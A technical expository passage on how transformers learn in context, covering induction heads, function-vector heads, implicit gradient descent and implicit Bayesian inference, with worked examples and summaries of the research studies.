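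rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≈ xᵢ₋₁,  where aᵢⱼ = exp(c·[j = i−1]) / Σₘ exp(c·[m = i−1])

The square bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Every position now has a record of its predecessor (a marker at the start of the text gives the first A a predecessor too):

```
position       0         1         2    3    4
token          (start)   A         B    C    A
predecessor    –         (start)   A    B    C
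```

The second head is the induction head. Its query is the current token, xₜ, and its keys are the records that the first head wrote:

bⱼ = exp(c · xₜ·rⱼ) / Σₘ exp(c · xₜ·rₘ)

At position 4 the current token is A, and only position 2 has A as its predecessor. With *c* = 5, position 2 gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention. The head then copies the token at that position into the third compartment, which raises the probability of B:

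output = Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ ≈ x₂ = B

### When the matches disagree

If A has occurred several times, every position that follows an A gets the same score. The induction head divides its attention equally among these positions and outputs an average of the tokens there. For large *c*, each token's share of that average is the fraction of earlier As that it followed.

Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences that were each generated by a different Markov chain with two or three states. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Because the transition probabilities differed from sequence to sequence, the networks had to estimate them from the context. The networks learned the circuit above, and their predictions were close to optimal.

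Take the sequence A B A B A C A B A. There are four earlier As, and B followed three of them:

| Next state | Times it followed A | Share the head copies | Best estimate | Share of the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| B | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

The best estimate assumes that all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. If state *j* has followed state *i* on c_ij of N_i occasions and there are *k* states, it is

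(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of each transition. It keeps A possible after only four observations, whereas simple copying rules it out. The difference shrinks with more data. After 300 Bs in 400 transitions, the estimate for B is 301/403, or almost 0.75.

The last column shows the prediction of a network that counts states and ignores their order. The network favours A, even though A has never followed A. Edelman and colleagues' networks went through this stage in training. They began by giving every state equal probability, then used counts of single states, and then switched quickly to counts of pairs.

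### The case made in 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They identified these heads by how they behaved on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and made the attended token more probable (copying). Because the tokens were random, ordinary knowledge of language couldn't help.

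They followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to its final level, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no abrupt rise in the token-loss difference.

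The models' errors are also what we would expect from a mechanism that copies whatever followed last time. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". But they became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

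k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. This does the work of the previous-token head and makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models with the change now showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

Their best evidence came from removing heads. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the token-loss difference depended on the induction heads. The evidence was only suggestive for small models with MLPs (layers that process each position separately), because in-context learning in those models could come from attention and MLPs working together.

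They had no such ablations for the full-scale models. They also had at most 15 snapshots of each model's training, so the evidence that changes happened at the same time was weaker. Another plausible explanation, they noted, was that the jump might mark when a network first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms this ability produces, and a large model could contain many others. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

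The evidence for large models was a few examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test on random tokens. When a sentence was repeated in English, French and German, the same head attended to the word whose meaning should come next. Another head was given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Such heads match on meaning instead of identity, which makes it plausible that induction does more than literal copying, but a few chosen heads aren't enough to determine how much more.

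### How training builds the circuit

The jump seems less mysterious in a network simple enough for proofs. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a two-layer transformer that sees *N* pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each training step averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, the weights of a network of any size can move in only 19 directions, even though the network has 280,000 parameters when its vectors have length 100.

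In their experiments only three of the 19 directions ended up mattering, one for each step of the circuit. A network that could move only in those three learned just as well, even slightly faster. With some further assumptions, Muşat and colleagues proved that the steps appear in the reverse of the order in which the finished network uses them:

1. Copying comes first, after a time proportional to *N*. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, which includes the right label, so passing this average on is slightly better than predicting nothing.
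2. Matching comes next, after a time proportional to N². There is now something to gain from attending to the right label, and the untrained first head already gives each label a faint trace of its item.
3. The previous-token head comes last, also after a time proportional to N². By this point the other two steps are in place, so the pressure to sharpen that trace is strong and the head forms quickly.

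For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the circuit take about four times as long to form.

In the networks Edelman and colleagues trained, how strongly the first layer learned also depended on how close the second layer already was to correct. The networks learned to use the contents of the context before its order. When the researchers changed the training data so that counts of single states didn't help, the networks learned the pair-counting solution sooner, so an easy partial solution can delay a better one.

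The proof, like Shepard's derivation of his generalization curve, applies to any system that meets its assumptions. Those assumptions include two layers of attention, so the result extends to other transformers but gives no reason to expect the same order in a recurrent network.

### Answers that are not in the context

The rule in the prompt above turns "cloud" into "d5". At the arrow after "cloud", an induction head can find the earlier arrows and copy what came after them. This helps with the format, but the only answers it can copy are "p4", "n6" and "e5", which are all wrong. Matching on meaning would find a better example, but the head would still copy that example's answer, so something else has to apply the rule to "cloud".

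Researchers call a task extractive if the answer is somewhere in the prompt and abstractive if the model has to produce it, as when "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" calls for "Cairo". For abstractive tasks the leading candidate is the set of task-encoding heads that Yin and Steinhardt compared with induction heads. To find these heads, they ran a model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much this helped:

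score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

A function vector is the sum of the averages from the highest-scoring heads. In most of the twelve models, adding it to the computation on a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy that unshuffled examples give. The vector evidently encodes something like "give the capital", which the model can apply to a country that no example mentioned.

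Yin and Steinhardt found the sharp contrast in few-shot accuracy between these function-vector heads and induction heads only after separating the two groups. In seven of the twelve models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet heads in one group usually scored higher on the other group's measure than 90% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without allowing for this, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Earlier studies may have attributed to copying an effect that came from function vectors. The contrast also depends on model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two groups had similar effects.

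One later result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of a billion-parameter model. Its average score on simple function tasks fell by 19.5%, compared with 4% when they removed random heads. But they chose the induction heads by induction score alone, so some of the drop may come from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

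Induction heads may develop into function-vector heads during training. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They suggest testing this by suppressing induction heads during training. They also consider that these heads may keep doing both jobs and score lower on induction only because their attention spreads.

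Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to this. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of its loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, that is, those that completed a pair already seen in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens were left out rather than how many.

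The altered model could still do abstractive in-context learning. Across 34 tasks with five examples each, it averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%. When no example shared its answer with the question, so that copying an answer could not succeed, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Only one of the altered model's 128 heads became strong at prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model, and there was no sudden change. Function-vector heads still formed, and the abstractive tasks still depended on them.

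This is strong evidence against the jump being a necessary stage in developing few-shot learning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that few-shot learning builds on some earlier ability, because the altered model could still copy to some extent. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run for each kind of model, though a larger pair of models showed similar trends. The token-loss difference over all tokens got worse as the altered model trained, which is further evidence that this measure doesn't track few-shot ability.

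Encouraging induction doesn't reliably help either. Sabry and Belz added short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, to the training text for models of three sizes, keeping total computation the same. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance stayed about the same. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on the function tasks.

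### A circuit or a function

The definition that Olsson and colleagues use mentions only what a head does on repeated random tokens, so different circuits could satisfy it, and some do. In the circuit described above, the first head changes the keys that the second head searches. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another arrangement in GPT-2, which Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out in detail. On "A B C A" it works like this:

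1. At the final A, the first head finds the earlier A and writes down its position, 1.
2. The second head uses this to form its query, moves one place forward and attends to position 2.
3. It copies the token there, B.

The first circuit labels every token with its predecessor before any search. The second finds the earlier A and then moves to the next token, so it needs the vectors that the layers share to carry position information. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had no such information in those vectors, so they couldn't have used the second circuit. Their one-layer models with blended keys do the same job in a third way, without an earlier head.

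"Induction head" therefore names a function that several different circuits can perform. The mistake with "Mrs Potter" should appear with any of them, since it follows from matching and copying. Other properties depend on the circuit. Suppose the first head in the second arrangement divides its attention equally among the four earlier As in A B A B A C A B A. Its output is then an average of four position vectors. If the vectors for different positions are perpendicular, each correct position gets a score of *c*/4 instead of *c*. With *c* = 5, the second head puts about 70% of its attention on the four correct positions, compared with 99% in the first arrangement. Training could compensate for this weakness, which is specific to the second arrangement, with a larger *c*.

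Real induction heads also do more than either diagram shows. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the first circuit in a two-layer model. They fed the real text to the connections the circuit uses and unrelated text to all other routes through the induction heads. If the circuit fully explained what the heads do, the loss on each token would stay the same. On a scale where 0% means no better than assuming that the heads do nothing, the simple circuit explained 28.2% of their effect. Adding extra routes by which a token's identity reaches the heads, and matches up to three tokens long, raised this to 55.2%. Including a behavior they call parroting, in which one of the heads also copies words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches, raised it to 73.5%.

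Many studies of induction heads measure matching but not copying. Yin and Steinhardt, like Şahin and colleagues, pick out induction heads using scores that record only where a head attends. In Şahin and colleagues' altered model, six of the ten heads with the highest scores attended to the right place but made the matched token less probable, which is the opposite of copying.

Ji-An and colleagues extend the comparison to human memory. People who recall a list of words in any order tend to move from one word to a neighbour on the list, and more often forwards than backwards. An established model explains this by a slowly drifting context stored with each word. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then cues the words that came next. The model closely resembles the second circuit mathematically, with context in place of position, and an induction head in GPT-2 spread its attention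 around the matched word in a similar pattern. This suggests that systems other than transformers could also reach the solution of finding an old item and moving on from it, although a likeness to a model of memory doesn't establish that neurons carry out the same steps.

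## Implicit gradient descent: a learning step computed in the forward pass

Attention can combine the answers of several examples into a new one, whereas an induction head can only return something already in the context. With the right weights, the combined answer is exactly what a small model would predict after one step of gradient descent on those examples. Implicit gradient descent is the proposal that in-context learning works this way, with a forward pass (one run of the network from input to prediction) computing what training on the examples would compute.

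### One step of regression as attention

The standard test case is linear regression. Each example pairs an input vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, and some unknown vector *w* gives every answer as w · xᵢ. The learner has to find *w*, which belongs to a small regression model and is not one of the transformer's own weights. The error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and a step of gradient descent with learning rate *r* moves *w* in the direction that lowers this error fastest:

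w ← w − r Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If *w* starts at zero, the term w · xᵢ drops out, and one step gives

w = r Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

For a new input *q*, the prediction is then

w · q = r Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · q)

The right-hand side is linear attention. The example inputs are the keys, their answers are the values, and the new input is the query. An attention layer can therefore produce the prediction without computing *w* as a separate step.

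Suppose the examples are x = (1, 0) with y = 2 and x = (0, 1) with y = −1, the query is (1, 1), and r = 1. Gradient descent gives w = 2(1, 0) − 1(0, 1) = (2, −1), which predicts 2 − 1 = 1. Attention gives the same result without computing w. The query's dot product with each key is 1, so the output is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1. Neither example has y = 1. If the query is (1, 0) instead, the output is 2, which is also what an induction head would copy from the first example, so copying can be a special case of the regression step.

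A single step is enough here because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose we replace the second example with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, which w = (2, −1) still fits. One step at r = 1 now gives w = (3, 1), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 4 instead of 1. Both examples add to the first component of *w*, so it overshoots. Gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps, and a transformer can do the same with more layers. Each layer subtracts the regression model's current prediction from each yᵢ, and the next layer applies the same sum to the remaining errors.

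This algebra shows that the architecture can carry out gradient descent, but not that training leads a network to do so, or that language models do so when they learn from a prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, warn against inferring what pretrained models do from what some set of weights could do.

### What the architecture can do

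In 2022, two groups working in parallel found weights that make a transformer carry out gradient descent in its forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), from one of these groups, gives weights for a single layer of linear attention that carries out exactly one step when each token contains both an example's input and its answer.

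The other group's paper, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022), used ordinary transformer layers and put inputs and answers in separate tokens. It showed that such layers can move, multiply, divide and add numbers, then chained these operations into a step of gradient descent on one example. It also used them to build a second algorithm that solves ridge regression (regression with a penalty on large weights) by updating the exact solution one example at a time. For inputs with *d* dimensions, the second algorithm needs vectors whose length grows with d², whereas the gradient step only needs vectors whose length grows with *d*.

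Later papers added more algorithms. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers can approximate faster methods than gradient descent for logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) constructed attention weights that imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. These results weaken the argument from capacity. If attention can carry out so many algorithms, its ability to carry out gradient descent is little reason to think that a trained network does so.

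### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs, and drew new tasks at every training step. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate.

Different computations can give the same predictions, so the paper also compares the weights. After correction for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights were so close to the hand-built ones that a layer with the average of the two had the same loss. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, the predictions of the layer and of gradient descent got worse to the same degree. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with slightly smaller steps, lowered the loss just as further steps of gradient descent did.

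This is very strong evidence about the mechanism, but it comes from a network that could hardly have learned anything else. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, reports a proof that one step of gradient descent is the best solution available to a single layer of linear attention when inputs are normally distributed. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a similar result by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best solution is a step that also rescales some directions. In Block's terms, the match is a design property with few possible realizers. We can expect the same match in other trained layers of this type, but a deeper network could solve the task in more ways.

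Deeper networks did in fact depart from the hand-built solution. With two or five layers of linear attention, they did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, which also changes the inputs at every step:

x ← x − γ Σᵢ (xᵢ · x)xᵢ

For a suitable γ, this shrinks the inputs most along the directions where they vary most, so that no direction dominates the next step. For five layers, a close match required tuning ten additional numbers, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now raised the loss. The agreement was worse with softmax attention, the kind in standard transformers.

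They also tried putting inputs and answers in separate tokens, as in an ordinary prompt. A two-layer network then did only as well as one step of gradient descent. Just before its performance jumped to that level, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They take this as evidence that the first layer copies each input and its answer into one token and the second layer carries out the gradient step. The circuit behind induction heads also begins by copying from a neighbouring token, so the two mechanisms may share a component.

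Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers with up to 16 layers on eight-dimensional regression. The best of them agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact best fit to the examples. With fewer than eight examples, many vectors *w* fit perfectly, and the network's predictions agreed with those of the shortest one. When the answers contained noise, the network came closest to the optimal Bayesian prediction. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

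Agreement with least squares doesn't show how a network computes its answer, because any good method, including gradient descent run for long enough, reaches the same one. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results by training small additional networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the transformer's activations. The sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the solution *w* around layer 12. This makes it plausible that the network solves the problem in stages, but both of the algorithms they had built use that sum, so the probes can't show which one the network uses.

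A better way to tell algorithms apart is to measure how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), using a 12-layer transformer, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. For each layer, they retrained only the final read-out to get predictions from that layer's activations. They compared these predictions with those of gradient descent and iterative Newton's method, which solves the same problem by repeatedly improving an estimate of a matrix inverse.

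The two methods differ greatly in speed. Suppose that in some direction, a step of gradient descent leaves 90% of the error. Each further step leaves 90% of what remains, while each Newton iteration squares the remaining fraction:

gradient descent after k steps: 0.9ᵏ

Newton after k iterations: 0.9^(2ᵏ)

After five rounds, gradient descent still has 59% of the original error, and Newton's method has about 3%.

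In the middle of the network, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving the inputs 100 times more variance in some directions than in others. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps, but the transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as before.

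These results rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, at least for this network, but they don't show that the network uses Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and another such method fit about as well as Newton's. They also cite later work in which a variant of gradient descent reaches the same speed by approximating the inverse implicitly, so "a variant of gradient descent" and "a second-order method" may describe much the same computation.

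The result also didn't carry over to another architecture. LSTMs trained in the same way learned regression in context, but with much larger errors, and they fit recent examples better than earlier ones. This resembles online gradient descent, which takes a step on each example as it arrives. Researchers have made the same comparison for Mamba. Fu and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's limited memory is the reason. If so, the bias towards recent examples is a realization property that distinguishes two in-context learners with the same task and training data.

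### Whether language models use it

All of these networks trained on nothing but regression. Language models train on text, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, tried to extend the account to them. They started from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Gradient descent on a layer with weights *W* adds a sum of products eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is an error signal from example *i*. For an input *q*, the layer's output becomes

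(W + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ)q = Wq + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ · q)

The last term again has the form of linear attention. Attention to the examples in a prompt adds a term of this form, so Dai and colleagues treat the attention values as gradients and call in-context learning implicit fine-tuning.

The derivation leaves out the softmax, which real models use. Also, the vectors eᵢ in fine-tuning come from a loss, whereas the values in an attention layer can be any vectors. The shared form doesn't show that the values behave like errors, so the case for implicit gradient descent depends on the experiments.

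Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, in one pass through the same examples as in the prompt. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, the models also got 86% and 89% right in context. But in-context learning was often far more accurate, and a method that gets nearly everything right will also get most of a weaker method's corrections right, however it works. On one sentiment task, for example, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% in context.

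Dai and colleagues also found that fine-tuning and in-context learning changed the output of attention in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a flaw in this measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to a standard length before subtracting the baseline, which can give two random, unrelated changes a score of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average was only 0.102. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as high. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention weights, the trained model did better than the untrained one on three of five tasks.

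Deutch and colleagues also object that a forward pass can't compute the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer. That change depends on error signals from later layers, but in a forward pass a layer has information only from earlier ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that avoids this problem by having each layer learn from its own provisional prediction. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

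Shen and colleagues also object that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices have far fewer. This is weak evidence, because rewriting a network in different coordinates can fill in the zeros without changing what it computes. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves note that only certain products of the matrices have to match.

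Their argument from order is better. A gradient step over a whole set of examples is a sum, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders. Its in-context predictions varied considerably, and more than its predictions after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning method processed the examples in sequence.

They also fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer on one to eight examples from each of four tasks, then compared the ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. Fine-tuning and in-context learning agreed less than two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also worked poorly with so few examples, reaching 42% accuracy on a news-topic classification task with eight examples and 69% with 512.

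These results count heavily against the claim that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the language model itself. They count less against the possibility that a language model's activations contain a much smaller model, like the *w* of the regression example, which the forward pass improves by gradient steps. Shen and colleagues could not search every part of the network for such a model. But nobody in this debate has shown that a language model contains one, and the account's success on regression does not show it either.

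### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a different link between context and weights, which is exact and holds for softmax attention too. In a transformer, attention passes a vector to an MLP, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix *W*. Let *a* be this vector for the current token without the context, and let *b* be the same vector with the context. Now define a change of weights

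ΔW = W(b − a)aᵀ / (a · a)

Applying the changed weights to *a* gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(b − a) = Wb

So the MLP with changed weights gives the same output for the token alone as it gives with its original weights for the token in context. For example, take W = (2, −1), a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1). The context lowers the result from W·a = 2 to W·b = 1. The formula gives ΔW = (−1, 0), and the new weights (1, −1) applied to a also give 1.

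This version leaves out connections that carry a vector past the attention layer or the MLP, but the result can be extended to include them. Innocenti and Achour (2025) generalized the result to every position and layer of a more realistic transformer in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) did the same for the designs behind Gemma, Llama and other language models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In one test, they had Gemma 3 write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. They recalculated the weight changes for every token, and the altered model gave almost the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model gave with it.

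The identity proves that we can always redescribe the effect of context on such a block as a change in its weights, but it doesn't determine which algorithm produces the effect. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and for recurrent layers as well as attention. It also holds for an induction head that feeds an MLP. The network never computes the weight change itself. We can work out ΔW only after running the network with the context to get *b*. Infinitely many other changes would give the same output, and Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest.

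Dherin and colleagues also show that the successive weight changes, as tokens arrive, take the form of gradient descent. They point out that any series of additions to the weights can be described this way. If a step adds some matrix *G*, we can always write down a loss that falls steadily in the direction of *G*, which makes the step a gradient step on that loss. The loss is therefore constructed to fit the step, whereas in regression the examples determine the loss before the step is computed. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, they recover the regression step exactly, but this again shows what the architecture can do.

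The experiments by Dherin and colleagues are more informative, because they could have come out differently. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced test error similarly. The changes also became smaller as the context grew, as we would expect of a learner settling on an answer. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the changes did not settle.

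ΔW still differs from a fine-tuning update, which is the same for all later questions, because it depends on *a* and therefore on the current token. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single fixed change that would approximate these token-dependent changes in a one-layer regression transformer. They fitted it to as many as 100 queries, and it worked better on new queries as they used more. If a fixed change worked this well in a language model, that would be evidence that the model had learned a reusable rule from the prompt, which the identity alone can't show.

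## Implicit Bayesian inference, and whether the accounts are rivals

How far a learner should trust a few examples depends on what it had reason to expect beforehand. If most regression tasks in training had small weights *w*, two noisy examples that suggest a large *w* are probably misleading. Implicit Bayesian inference is the account on which in-context learning allows for this. The system weighs the tasks it might be facing by how well each explains the context, and its prediction is an average over those tasks:

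P(y | context) = Σ_θ P(y | θ, context) · P(θ | context)

Here θ stands for a possible task (an integral replaces the sum if the tasks form a continuum). P(θ | context) is the task's posterior probability, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | context) ∝ P(context | θ) · P(θ)

The last factor is the prior, the task's probability before any context. For a trained network, the natural candidate is how often each task came up in training.

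### Moving the weight between two tasks

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the task is either to name each country's capital or to name its largest city. The prior probability is 20% for the capital task and 80% for the largest-city task. Suppose also that each pair follows the prompt's task 90% of the time and otherwise gives the other task's answer.

"Italy: Rome" fits both tasks equally well, so it doesn't change the odds. "Turkey: Ankara" is nine times as probable under the capitals task as under the other, so it multiplies the odds of capitals by nine. "Brazil: Brasília" and "Canada: Ottawa" each do the same.

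| Examples that tell the tasks apart | Odds, capital to largest city | Weight on capitals | Probability of "Bern" after "Switzerland:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 4 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 9 : 4 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 81 : 4 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 729 : 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last column is the posterior average. After one example, it is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.65. In logarithms, the update is a sum:

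log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log likelihood ratio of each example

Each informative example adds log 9, or about 2.2. The formula specifies the output probabilities, but it doesn't require the system to store a list of tasks or to multiply anything.

### A proof for synthetic text

Xie and colleagues gave the account its best-known form in 2021. They imagined documents each generated by a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and emits a token each time. A "concept" sets the probabilities of those changes and stays the same throughout a document. A model will continue such documents better if it infers the concept. Their real-world example was Wikipedia biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation.

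Prompts don't look like these documents. After "Albert Einstein was German", a biography would go on to his occupation, but a prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Every such jump is improbable under the training distribution, so the standard theorems, which assume that the data come from the model, don't apply. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples can still pick out the right concept. As their number grows, the most probable answer under the training distribution becomes the right answer for the prompt's concept, provided that for every rival concept

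evidence per example against the rival > error from the unnatural joins

Longer examples help because they increase the left side but not the right. Both the inputs and their pairing with answers provide evidence.

The theorem assumes that the model has fitted the training distribution perfectly, that the prompt's concept is among those in training, and that the separator between examples doesn't strongly favour any concept. It also assumes that every change of state is possible under the right concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

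Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting with 64 examples, a 16-layer transformer reached 84.7%, and an LSTM with a quarter as many parameters reached 95.8%, perhaps because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. In-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept or when their transitions were random. It also failed on prompts from concepts that were not in training, as we would expect from the formula, since a task with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero.

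Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Even an exact Bayesian predictor could be somewhat sensitive to their order, because the examples are not independent under the training distribution. In these documents, the hidden state carries over from one example to the next.

### The martingale test

For some data, order shouldn't matter at all. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives a probability of heads for the 51st. We then let it generate tosses 51 to 74 itself and ask about the 75th. Averaged over many such runs, the answer should be the same, because the model's own guesses contain no new information about the coin. This is the martingale property:

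P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)  for every k

A Bayesian who starts with all biases of the coin equally likely predicts heads with probability 3/5 after two heads and a tail. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6. The average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6, which is 3/5 again.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent when they generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short patient records written in words. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the coin shrank more slowly with extra data than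 a Bayesian's would.

The test is good because it doesn't require guessing the model's prior. With enough data, all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same predictions, so a clear failure counts against all of them. Small errors accumulate, however, which is one reason for caution. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Falck and colleagues kept most of their runs short for this reason and found failures in those too.

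They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the failures rule out only a Bayesian predictor that treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption may not hold for a model trained on text, because lists of numbers in real documents often have trends. A predictor whose prior allows for trends can fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly.

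Passing wouldn't prove much either. Suppose a predictor moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new result. If the probability is 0.6, it rises to 0.64 after a head and falls to 0.54 after a tail. The expected value is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.6, so the predictor has the martingale property. But it gives recent tosses more weight, so it isn't the predictor the test was meant to find.

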